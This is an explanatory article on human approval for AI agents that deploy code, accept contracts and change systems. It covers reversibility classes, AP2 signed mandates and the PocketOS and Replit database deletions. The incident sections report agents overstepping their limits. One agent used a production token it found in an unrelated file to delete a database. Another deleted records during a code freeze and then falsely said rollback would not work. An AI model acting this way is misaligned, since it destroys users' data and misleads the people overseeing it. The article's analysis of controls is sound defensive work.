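# Human approval for AI agents that deploy code, sign contracts and change systems

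## Which actions by an AI agent are consequential even though no money moves?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a task by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as a folder of files, a mailbox, a web browser or a company database. Where a chatbot would give advice about a faulty web page, an agent with the right tools can edit the page's code and put the new version online. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Human approval for agents means holding some of those actions back until a person agrees to them. The most detailed approval schemes concern payments, but agents also release software, accept contract terms and delete data, and a mistake in any of these can cost an organisation as much as a bad payment.

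An agent uses a tool by sending a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and the details, such as "delete file" and a file name. Most calls that matter also need a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets whoever holds it act on a system. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) explains that ChatGPT, for instance, can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has switched on a Drive tool or supplied login details or access tokens through some other tool. The effect of a call depends largely on which system the credential opens. Engineers call the live systems and data that customers or staff depend on "production", as opposed to test copies. A deletion command that wastes ten minutes of an engineer's time on a test copy can stop a business in production, and the command may look identical in both.

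Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them into tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting. Action tools, which change things, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads measure installations rather than how often agents call the tools, so the trend may mostly reflect what developers were trying out.

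### One request, four stages

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to fix the bug that makes discount codes fail, then deploy the fix. The agent reads the code, edits a copy and runs some tests. It then proposes an action, in this case a tool call that would make the shop's deployment service replace the running version with the new one. This hasn't affected any customers yet, because the proposal is only text.

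Next, something authorises the call. That may be the developer clicking "allow", a written rule that permits deployments on weekdays, a second AI model that screens requests, or just the fact that the agent holds a working credential. The deployment service then carries out the action. It is the executor, the system that does the work and could still refuse it. Finally, the change takes effect and shoppers start loading the new code.

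Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system that keeps these stages in separate components. The agent submits a structured request, one layer checks it against the task the user declared, and a gateway performs it. The gateway keeps the passwords and keys, so a hijacked agent has none to copy. Ordinary operating systems, they argue, check whether a program may reach a resource, but not whether the action fits what the user asked for. The design also includes points at which a person must confirm an action, and its examples list sending emails, committing code and deploying services alongside transferring funds.

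### Releasing code, signing contracts, modifying systems

Releasing code replaces the version of a program that people use with a new one. If a fix for discount codes also sends orders to the wrong address or crashes the app on older phones, shoppers will have those problems until someone withdraws the new version.

An agent signs a contract when it accepts terms on behalf of a person or organisation. For example, a company's agent might tick a box accepting a confidentiality agreement to get a supplier's technical documents. No payment follows, but the company may now be bound by limits on who can read the documents and what it can build with them.

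An agent can modify a system by deleting data, changing who has access to what, or altering configuration, the settings that control how software behaves. In autumn 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update page numbers in old lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back from lunch to a note saying the agent had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered them from copies on Dropbox, a file storage service. Changes to permissions and configuration are often harder to notice. If an agent shares a folder with "anyone with the link", or turns off a nightly backup that was slowing its work, there may be no visible symptom for months.

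### What makes an action consequential

A consequential action here means one that changes something outside the conversation and is hard or impossible to undo. Four properties affect how hard it is to undo: whether it can be reversed at all, how far its effects reach, whether it creates a commitment to outsiders, and whether it runs faster than people can stop it.

Rolling back an agent does not necessarily undo its actions. For example, restarting an agent does not restore a database it deleted. *Revisable by Design (2026)* distinguishes the agent's own context, which its operator can always truncate to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which is only partly recoverable.

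For the outside world, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a true undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever acted must already have the power to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log of every change might meet the first condition and neither of the others. From there they build five classes, with a suggested policy for each:

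| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | The agent acts alone |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
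| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never without explicit authorisation |

Their experiments show that undoing an agent's action can do damage even when the undo appears to succeed. In one, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the saved original. This erased the later work in all eight cases. A more careful method compares the original with both sets of edits. It removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but when they touched the same line it left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row added since, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. These were small synthetic tests chosen to probe particular claims, so they show that the problem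 exists but not how common it is.

*POLAR (2026)*, by Kang and colleagues, gives each action a score between 0 and 1, rather than a class, based on whether a later action could undo it. If another action exactly inverts it, the score is *w*, the weight of the recorded link between the two. If another action only compensates for it, the score is *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the weight of the remaining loss. With *w* = 1 and *l* = 0.3, a compensable action scores 0.7. An action that is reversible only within a bound, such as a booking with a cancellation deadline, scores *w* while the bound holds and 0 after that. An external side effect always scores 0.

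An action that moves no money can still be hard to undo once it affects people outside the company. If an agent emails a customer promising delivery by Friday, the company can delete its copy, but the customer has read the promise and may have turned down another supplier. A leaked document is hard to undo for the same reason. Restoring a backup doesn't change what outsiders have learned or decided.

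Reach is the number of people and systems that an action touches, and the agent's tools and credentials set its upper limit. A tool that adds an entry to one calendar has much less reach than one that controls a web browser or a whole computer. Such general-purpose tools made up only 14% of the tools in Stein's collection but 45% of the downloads. Stein also estimates stakes, using a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work by this measure, such as editing files. However, because the method rates stakes by occupation, it doesn't distinguish between editing a draft memo and editing the configuration file of a live hospital system.

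An agent's speed matters because a person can step in only if they notice in time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped a developer's files at that rate. If the rate was steady, a user who noticed after 30 seconds would already have lost about 14,000 files. A stop button is more useful for a release that goes to 1% of customers in the first hour.

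An action can have some of these properties without the others, so no single test for "dangerous" actions is reliable. Suppose the shop's new release, on its first run, deletes customer accounts it classifies as duplicates. An engineer can restore the old code in a minute, but the accounts will still be missing. Closing the folder that was shared with the whole internet takes one click, but anyone who downloaded the contents keeps them. The confidentiality agreement affects only one supplier and isn't urgent, but the company cannot withdraw from it unilaterally.

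The same deletion can fall into different classes depending on its circumstances, such as whether a backup works, so the command's name alone doesn't show how serious the outcome will be. Baude lost an afternoon at most, thanks to Dropbox. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the finished edit of a Swedish reality series disappeared weeks before broadcast and the backup had failed, so hundreds of people now face months of recutting from raw footage. Whether an agent caused the loss is disputed. The broadcaster blamed human factors and the backup system but did not rule out AI.

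### How often agents take such actions

The best-known attempt to count such actions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. It also uses sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish. To protect customers' privacy, Claude read the API calls in context and rated each for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant following explicit instructions. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their ratings.

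Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Among the groups, deploying fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6 for risk, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 2.2. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons and could not tell whether the trades were real, so the gap is weak evidence. Still, the ratings don't support the idea that an action is riskier simply because money moves.

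Several of the headline figures probably make the situation look better than it is. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, "no human involved" was nearly always right, but Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. Human involvement also fell as work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Other errors could make the situation look worse than it is, because a customer may review an agent's output in a system that Anthropic cannot see, and several of the riskiest groups looked like security tests. The data exclude agents built on other companies' models and uses so rare that the privacy rules filtered them out. They also end in early 2026, which is a long time ago for this technology.

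The 0.8% is a share of calls, and a programming agent may make dozens of harmless reads and edits for every release, which lowers the percentage. The figure also depends on what counts as irreversible, which is hard to decide even for people who study the question closely. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft classifications in *Can You Undo It?*, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, he matched the draft in 75 cases and chose a more severe class in 67. A faulty release or an overly broad permission may well count as reversible and still do its damage before anyone reverses it.

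Even taken at face value, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. Most were probably what somebody wanted, since an email that cannot be unsent is usually fine. But if one in a thousand of them were a mistake, every million calls would contain eight irreversible errors. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one such action. Real calls are not independent, because irreversible ones are presumably concentrated in agents that send emails or run live systems, so many agents make almost none and a few make a lot.

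### Approving now and having authorised earlier

"A human in the loop" can mean someone who sees an agent's proposed command to delete a table and approves or rejects it, or someone who wrote an instruction last month and isn't watching when the agent acts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat the choice of level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability.

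The person at the screen can judge the actual action, until approval fatigue sets in and they start clicking through the requests. Someone who authorised the work earlier agreed to a description of actions that did not yet exist, as Baude did in agreeing to renumbering. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives a typical standing instruction, which is to take the top bug from the list every night at 2am, attempt a fix and open a draft of the change for colleagues to review. Stopping at a draft is sensible because a person still decides whether to release the change, but a scheduled run doesn't have to stop there. According to Anthropic's documentation from spring 2026, these routines ran with no approval prompts and could run commands and use whatever outside services the user had connected. By August Anthropic had changed the wording to allow for runs that stop and wait for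 the user. Payment schemes deal with the person's absence through a mandate, a signed record of what they authorised that a third party can check.

Some users switch off the approval prompts but keep watching the agent. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers (a turn is the agent's work between two user messages). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users did not interrupt the agent in more than 90% of turns. The 73% figure doesn't separate people who approved an action from those who only started the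 work, because it counts calls with a human involved "in some way", and a person's messages can remain in the record long after that person has left.

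## How do payment schemes prove that a person agreed, and does the method carry over?

A record that a person was involved in an agent's work is little use if that person later denies agreeing to the result. Payments run into this problem early, because the shop, the card company and the customer may disagree about an order, and one of them has to absorb the loss. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a public specification for proving what a customer authorised an agent to buy. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 version dealt mainly with customers who stay to approve each purchase. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases made in the customer's absence.

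Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. The alliance has one working group for agent payments and another for how agents prove their authority in general, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as a way to establish who may do what, on whose behalf and under what constraints. The same questions apply to actions that don't involve money.

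### From draft to receipt

AP2 relies on signed mandates. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a person gives the agent authority, and the agent later proves that it has that authority. For example, a customer might authorize an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers for up to $200.

1. The agent drafts the mandate: one pair, this model, from this merchant, for no more than $200.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the draft to the customer. This is a screen run by ordinary, predictable software. AP2 forbids a language model here, since a manipulated model could display one thing and submit another.
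3. If the customer agrees, the trusted surface obtains a digital signature on the mandate. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if anyone alters the text. The key belongs either to the customer's own digital credential or to the company that provides the agent, and the agent must have no way to use that company's key by itself.
4. The agent stores the mandate and presents it when a verifier asks for proof. A verifier is a party that must be satisfied before the action goes ahead. The merchant checks the permission to buy these goods, and the customer's card provider checks the permission to pay.
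5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the purchase with the mandate, again in ordinary code.
6. The verifier returns a signed receipt that records acceptance or refusal and identifies the exact mandate it received.

The mandate includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's final basket, so the agent cannot swap the goods after the customer has agreed. This is a form of approval binding, which technically links the action approved to the action executed. Mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute.

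The precautions follow from the assumption in AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions from an attacker. The document therefore treats every agent, including the customer's own, as a potential attacker.

The signatures protect the mandate only from step 3 onwards, so a false product description or a doctored tool result can still lead the agent to draft a bad mandate, which the customer may then sign. Aviv and colleagues catalogue 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high. They conclude that valid signatures alone do not show that a purchase reflects what the customer wanted. No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so they built their own test system. Their attacks therefore show what is possible, but not how often it happens.

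A sequence of later steps can produce an outcome that does not match the authorisation, even if each step is valid by itself. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such sequences when they modelled AP2 and three other protocols mathematically in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*.

### Closed and open mandates

A closed mandate covers one particular transaction. If the customer is present, they see the final basket, price and merchant, and sign for exactly those terms.

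An open mandate covers transactions that don't exist yet. The customer signs a set of constraints along with the agent's public key, which lets others recognise the agent's signature. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it writes a closed mandate for that basket, signs it with its own key and sends both mandates to the verifier. The agent's signature counts because the open mandate includes its key, but only for purchases that meet the constraints.

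AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example of an open mandate that allows up to $200 at one merchant and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds later the agent closes it at $199. The verifier can confirm that $199 is within the limit, but not whether it was a good price.

The same document defines eight constraints, and a computer can evaluate all of them by comparing values. For example, the payee must be on a list, or the date must fall within a range. A budget also requires a running total. If the limit is $1,000 and the agent has spent $850, any purchase over $150 fails. Someone other than the agent has to keep that total, because a hijacked agent could reset it to zero.

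Even spending limits have to be written carefully. One of AP2's examples sets a maximum of 100.50 in a field that the same page defines as a whole number of cents. One programmer might read that as $100.50, another as about a dollar, and a third might reject the mandate as malformed.

AP2 requires verifiers to treat any constraint they don't recognise as failed. Suppose the customer allows only refundable tickets, and an airline's older software has no rule for "refundable". If the software skipped that constraint and checked the rest, the agent could buy a non-refundable ticket with the customer's apparent consent. Every constraint rules out some transactions, so ignoring one can only widen the agent's authority beyond what the person signed. Skipping unknown constraints would also give attackers a reason to look for verifiers with outdated software.

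The rule will block some harmless purchases, so AP2 distinguishes a constraint that the verifier cannot evaluate from one that the purchase violates. If the verifier cannot evaluate a constraint, it returns an "unresolved constraint" error, and the agent may go back to the customer for a closed mandate. If the mandate doesn't permit the purchase, the attempt ends.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires anyone who adds a constraint to specify a unique name, a data format and an algorithm for evaluating it, and "good value" has no such algorithm. American Express's planned protection against agents' mistakes has a similar limit. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), claims may fail where the customer's intent was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

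### The same questions without a payment

AP2 presents payments as one use of a model that "could be applied more generally in the future", and it lets others define new types of mandate and constraint. Two independent designs show what wider use might look like.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a checkpoint between an agent and all its tools. A signed mandate lists the tools the agent may use, the permitted values for each, and any quotas or time-of-day limits. It also assigns each permission to one of three classes: run automatically, ask a person, or forbid. The checkpoint refuses anything the mandate doesn't cover, and no AI model takes part in the decision.

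*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes mandates for coding agents that release software packages and run cloud services. The person signs a mandate with a passkey, a login credential used with a fingerprint or device PIN. The service that the agent calls checks the mandate before granting access, and each riskier action needs a fresh approval that covers only that exact action. Racioppi's system is still under construction, and Ganesan has not built a full implementation. The two papers show that people can specify mandates for actions other than payments, but there are no results yet on how well such mandates work.

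Payments raise five questions that apply to other actions too. Here a signature means accepting a contract, not signing a mandate.

| Question | Payment | Deployment | Signature | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone authorise it? | Approval of this basket, or of purchases within limits | Approval of this version, or a rule for routine releases | Approval of this text, or of a standard form | Approval to delete these records, or a rule on how long to keep them |
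| Within what limits? | Amount, payee, date, total budget | Service, version, hours, share of customers | Other party, type of contract, length, maximum liability | Location, number and age of records |
| By whom? | The account holder | Whoever may release changes to that service | Someone with power to commit the organisation | Whoever is responsible for the data, who may not be the person with the password |
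| Who bears the loss? | Customer, card issuer or merchant, under law and card rules | Mostly the organisation and its customers | Whichever party the terms disadvantage, if they bind it | The organisation and anyone who needed the data |
| Can it be reversed? | Often, by refund or dispute | The code usually can; its effects may not | Only if the terms, the law or the other party allow it | Only from a working copy |

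The first three questions carry over fairly well. An organisation can record that a named engineer approved version 4.2 of a service for release on Tuesday, and a deployment service can check that record as a merchant checks a mandate. For contracts, however, the law of attribution determines whether an agent's act counts as the company's, and a technically valid mandate may not settle that question.

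The last two questions have much better answers for payments. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, US statutes typically cap a consumer's liability for unauthorised charges at $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards. The card issuer usually reimburses the customer first. It may then pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant can show, for example with a signed mandate, that the customer authorised the payment.

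The same evidence can hurt the customer, because the caps protect against unauthorised charges and a foolish purchase within a valid mandate is arguably authorised. American Express's planned cover would fill part of this gap, but only if the customer used a registered agent, the agent sent American Express an authenticated record of the customer's intent, and the customer first tried to return the goods where possible. ABC Money notes that American Express's framework for capturing intent had no live integrations in October 2026. EMVCo, the technical body for card payment specifications, has published a draft framework for agent payments. The payments industry has better answers than anyone else on this question, although some of them are still plans.

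### Where the comparison weakens

Capping the amount of a payment limits the direct loss. An agent tricked into buying unsuitable sneakers under a $200 mandate wastes at most $200. AP2 relies on this when it describes the worst-case impact of a bad choice as "strictly bounded". A deployment has no comparable number. Capping the number of changed lines or affected servers limits the size of the change, but not the harm it can do. A mandate can restrict an agent to one line of code in one service, and that line may still stop every order a shop receives.

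The method carries over to contracts only in part. A mandate can cap the price, the length of the contract and perhaps the company's liability. However, *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking whether agents have met their obligations, describes a legal agent that drafts a supply contract and waives an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover certain losses of the other. Everyone signs before anyone notices the waiver. The company could face a large bill later even if the price was well under its cap.

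A limit on how much an agent can delete is easy to misread, because the amount of data doesn't indicate its value. A limit of 100 records may still let the agent delete the only copy of a customer's contract, while a gigabyte of temporary files may be worth nothing.

Payments also involve a counterparty that can refuse. The merchant and the card provider are usually independent of the customer and may lose money if they accept a bad mandate. The shop's deployment service can also refuse a release, but the shop wrote the service's rules and can change them. A supplier is independent, but it may have little reason to question an agent that has just accepted terms unusually favorable to the supplier.

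In many companies one organisation will own the agent, the executor and the logs. AP2 lets one entity play several or all of the roles, provided that it takes on the responsibilities of each. The mandate's value as proof then depends on who needs to be convinced.

Mandates can still work against a hijacked agent. If the agent cannot reach the signing key or bypass the deployment service, it cannot approve its own release, even though the same company owns all three. This is probably the best reason to use mandates inside an organisation.

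The method proves much less to a doubtful outsider, because after a harmful release an administrator might be able to sign a new mandate, relax the check or delete the log entry. Racioppi proposes linking each log entry to the previous one and having an outside service timestamp the log at intervals, so that later edits can be detected. He acknowledges that an operator could still suppress entries before the next timestamp.

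Ganesan would send a fingerprint of the log so far to each service that the agent calls. This helps when another company runs the service, since the agent's owner cannot easily change that company's copy. It doesn't help when the agent edits a file on a developer's laptop, where no credential is involved. The only record of such an edit comes from the software that runs the agent, and Ganesan labels those records to show this.

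### A mandate for patching at night

A security patch is a small update that closes a known weakness in software. Suppose the online shop wants an agent to "install security patches on one service between 02:00 and 04:00", while its engineers sleep. The chosen service handles orders. An open mandate for a single night, with each constraint marked by what is needed to check it, might read:

1. Only the agent whose key appears in this mandate may use it. (Machine)
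2. The agent may install patches on the live orders service and nowhere else. (Machine)
3. Each installation must start between 02:00 and 03:30, Berlin time, and finish by 04:00. (Machine for the start; the finish is a prediction)
4. Each patch must carry the supplier's signature and appear on the supplier's list of security fixes. (Machine)
5. The agent may install at most five patches, each of them once. (Machine, with a running count)
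6. If the service fails its tests after a patch, the deployment service must restore the previous version. (Machine for the result; judgement for whether the tests cover what matters)
7. The patch must not change how the service behaves in any other important way. (Judgement)
8. The agent must hold back any patch that could seriously disrupt customers. (Judgement)

The deployment service has to check the time window against its own clock, because an agent that supplies the time can choose one inside the window. A patch that starts at 03:29 may hang past 04:00, and stopping it halfway could be worse than letting it finish. If the shop turned this into a nightly rule, it would also have to decide what happens on the last Sunday of October, when the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 occurs twice in Berlin. AP2's date constraint sets one start and one end, so a repeating window would need a new constraint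 type that specifies how to treat the repeated hour.

A machine can check constraint 4 only if the deployment service obtains the supplier's list itself. If the agent labels an update "security" and the service accepts the label without checking it, the label adds no protection. One of the review questions in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is whether any authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its own intentions. According to the paper, this question has no satisfactory answer for most current deployments.

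The shop has three options for constraints 7 and 8. It can replace them with something measurable, such as "restore the old version if more than 1% of orders fail within ten minutes". That would catch a crash but miss a patch that charges the wrong sales tax on every successful order. It can delete them and let the agent decide, which gives the agent more freedom than the original instruction suggests. Or it can keep them. Under AP2's rule, the deployment service would then refuse the installation because it can't evaluate them, and the decision would go back to a person.

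At 02:00 that person is asleep, so the patch waits until morning. The delay is harmless for a cosmetic update, but if the patch fixes a weakness that attackers are already exploiting, waiting may be riskier than installing it. The shop could accept that risk, have someone on call, or give the agent standing authority to install certain patches without asking.

Whatever it chooses, the shop needs a way to withdraw the mandate. If an engineer revokes it at 02:40, the deployment service should refuse the next patch, but it also needs a rule for the one it is installing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* asks whether revocation stops calls already in progress. The safe response might be to finish installing the patch or to restore the previous version, and someone has to choose in advance.

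A receipt would show that the deployment service accepted a patch under this mandate, but not that customers could still place orders afterwards or that the patch was a good idea. Racioppi states the general limit as "constraints bound authority, not judgment". He plans to measure what share of the permissions that pilot organisations need can be expressed in his constraint language, and to record each one that can't. Until such results exist, it is hard to know whether constraints 7 and 8 are exceptions or typical of work outside payments.

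## What has gone wrong when agents changed live systems without asking?

A mandate such as the one for night-time patching only helps if the executor checks it and can block a command. In two of the best-known incidents, an agent used access it already had to delete a production database, and no system blocked the command. One involved Replit, a service for building apps, in July 2025, and the other involved PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. Each database's owner at first believed the data was gone for good but later got it back.

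### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database on the servers of Railway, a hosting company. On Friday 24 April, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he published on X about 30 hours later.

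The agent could not continue with its login details because of a credential mismatch, so it looked for another credential. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an API token that let it send commands to Railway. It used the token to send a single command, "volumeDelete", for the volume (a virtual disk) that held the production database. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. Nine seconds later, the volume and the backups attached to it were gone.

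Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. By Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

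Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying this took 30 minutes. The 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch, about two days after the deletion.

### Where the accounts differ

Crane and Railway agree on the command, which both have published, but disagree about the token. Crane says he created it to add and remove web domains, that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token gives its holder full control. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab replies that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest available, and that narrower tokens existed. He also concedes that Railway's token screen made the broadest one the easiest to create.

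The documentation mostly supports Railway on this point. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token can do anything its owner can, while a project token works in only one environment, such as staging. A staging token could not have touched the live database. But the documentation also partly supports Crane. Apart from permissions for third-party apps, the listed tokens differ only in where they work. If his domains belonged to the live service, he would presumably have needed a production token, and the documentation describes none that can change a domain but not delete a disk.

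Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the last few months, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial backup with significant gaps. Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. His later statement is better evidence, because he had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, and so had little reason to exaggerate its success in recovering the data. No outsider seems to have checked that every record returned, and Railway's statements don't make clear which of its backups it used.

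There is much less evidence about the agent. Railway could see the request that reached its servers, but presumably not what happened inside Cursor beforehand, so that part depends on Crane's account. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that neither had made a statement about its part in the deletion.

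### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build and run an app by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, tried it for several days in July 2025 and posted about it on X as he went. His posts and the replies from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, are the main sources for what happened.

By the second week the app held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes, and had told the agent in writing to do nothing without his permission. According to Lemkin, the agent then ran a database command that erased the records. When he asked about it, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results and panicked. It also told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database, but the function worked when Lemkin tried it.

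Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent building an app would no longer work on live data. Masad also pointed to Replit's one-click restore and promised a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without changing anything.

The false statement about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion. A user who believed it might have given up, or started again and overwritten data that was still recoverable. At PocketOS, Railway's own dashboard was misleading because the deletion command also removed the entries for the backups. They looked unavailable, but Railway still held copies elsewhere. After a deletion, it is worth asking the storage provider what can be recovered before relying on the agent or the dashboard.

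### The missing controls

danilchenko, in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, a developer's blog post, counts Replit and PocketOS among four "production wipes" in ten months. A reader who replied to the post blamed missing structure, not a lack of capability in the agents. The PocketOS case supports this reading, because several different controls could have prevented the loss or made it trivial.

| What happened | Missing control | What it would have changed | What Railway did afterwards |
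|---|---|---|---|
| A token made for domain settings could delete a volume | A narrow token scope | Railway would have refused the command | Promised to make token scopes clearer |
| An agent doing test work found a key to production | Separation that covers credentials as well as data | The agent would have found nothing that worked on live systems | Urged customers to use connections that leave no token on disk |
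| The deletion took effect at once | Delayed deletion | PocketOS could have undone it itself | Added a 48-hour delay to API deletions |
| The volume's backups went with it | Backups in a separate place, under a different credential | PocketOS could have restored a recent copy itself | Delayed the deletion of backups too |
| One request was enough | A confirmation that the executor enforces | A person would have had a chance to say no | Chose the delay instead |

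The main control missing at Replit was a separation between test and production. Lemkin had declared a freeze, but the agent could still write to the live database, and he complained that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

Railway already had a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes, which *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) introduced in August 2025 for customers who had moved too fast or selected the wrong environment. It applied to deletions that people made in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, and they could reverse those with one click. Deletions made through the API skipped the grace period, and customers could not reverse them themselves. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now had the same delay.

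A delay has a big advantage over a confirmation because it doesn't require anyone to be present. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts rely on the API running a command as soon as it arrives. If every deletion waited for a person, those scripts would stall. With a delay, the scripts keep running and the data can be recovered for two days.

Someone still has to notice the deletion within those two days. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers' businesses depended on the database. If the agent had instead deleted an archive that nobody opens at weekends, a 48-hour window starting on Friday afternoon would have ended on Sunday, before anyone returned to work.

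Confirmations are also easy to get wrong. Crane sensibly wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, but his first example is typing the name of the volume, which an agent can do. His other suggestions, a text message or an email, would work only if the agent had no access to the phone or the mailbox.

The backup problem is only partly fixed. Railway's database guide, in a version from August 2026, still warns that wiping a volume, which empties it without removing it, deletes all its backups, and advises customers to export separate copies. The grace period applies to deleting the volume itself. Before the PocketOS incident, a customer, tlonny, had raised this danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about one day wiping production by mistake and losing the backups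 too.

Abdelwahab overstates the safety of Railway's connector for AI tools. He writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the connector gives it short-lived access and a fixed list of tools. That would be true only if the agent had no other way to reach Railway's systems. The PocketOS agent could run ordinary commands on a developer's machine and read the files there, and it used a token it found instead of the connector.

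### Instructions and enforced limits

Both agents had received written instructions, but these didn't protect either database. Lemkin had told his agent not to change anything. Crane says PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project settings, in addition to Cursor's own rules against destructive commands.

An instruction in a prompt is text that the model reads, and it makes the model less likely to produce commands that would break the instruction. If the model produces such a command anyway, the software around it sends the command on. Railway received a request containing a token, the word "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume. The request did not include the prompt, so Railway could not know that a rule existed. Its servers only had to check that the token was valid and covered that volume, and both were true.

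So the prompt affects how often an agent tries something forbidden, while the credential determines whether it succeeds. Suppose that good instructions reduce the chance of a destructive command to one in 100,000 jobs. If the jobs are independent, a company that runs 50,000 a year would still have about a 39% chance of at least one such command in a year. If the token cannot delete volumes, the agent cannot delete one with that token, however often it tries. Crane makes the same distinction when he calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

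A rule can also be placed in the software that runs the agent, between the prompt and the executor. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands before they leave the machine. These are real controls because ordinary code applies them, but they have to detect the dangerous command. A filter that looks for commands that delete local files may well allow a web request that deletes a remote disk. Guardrails can also have bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

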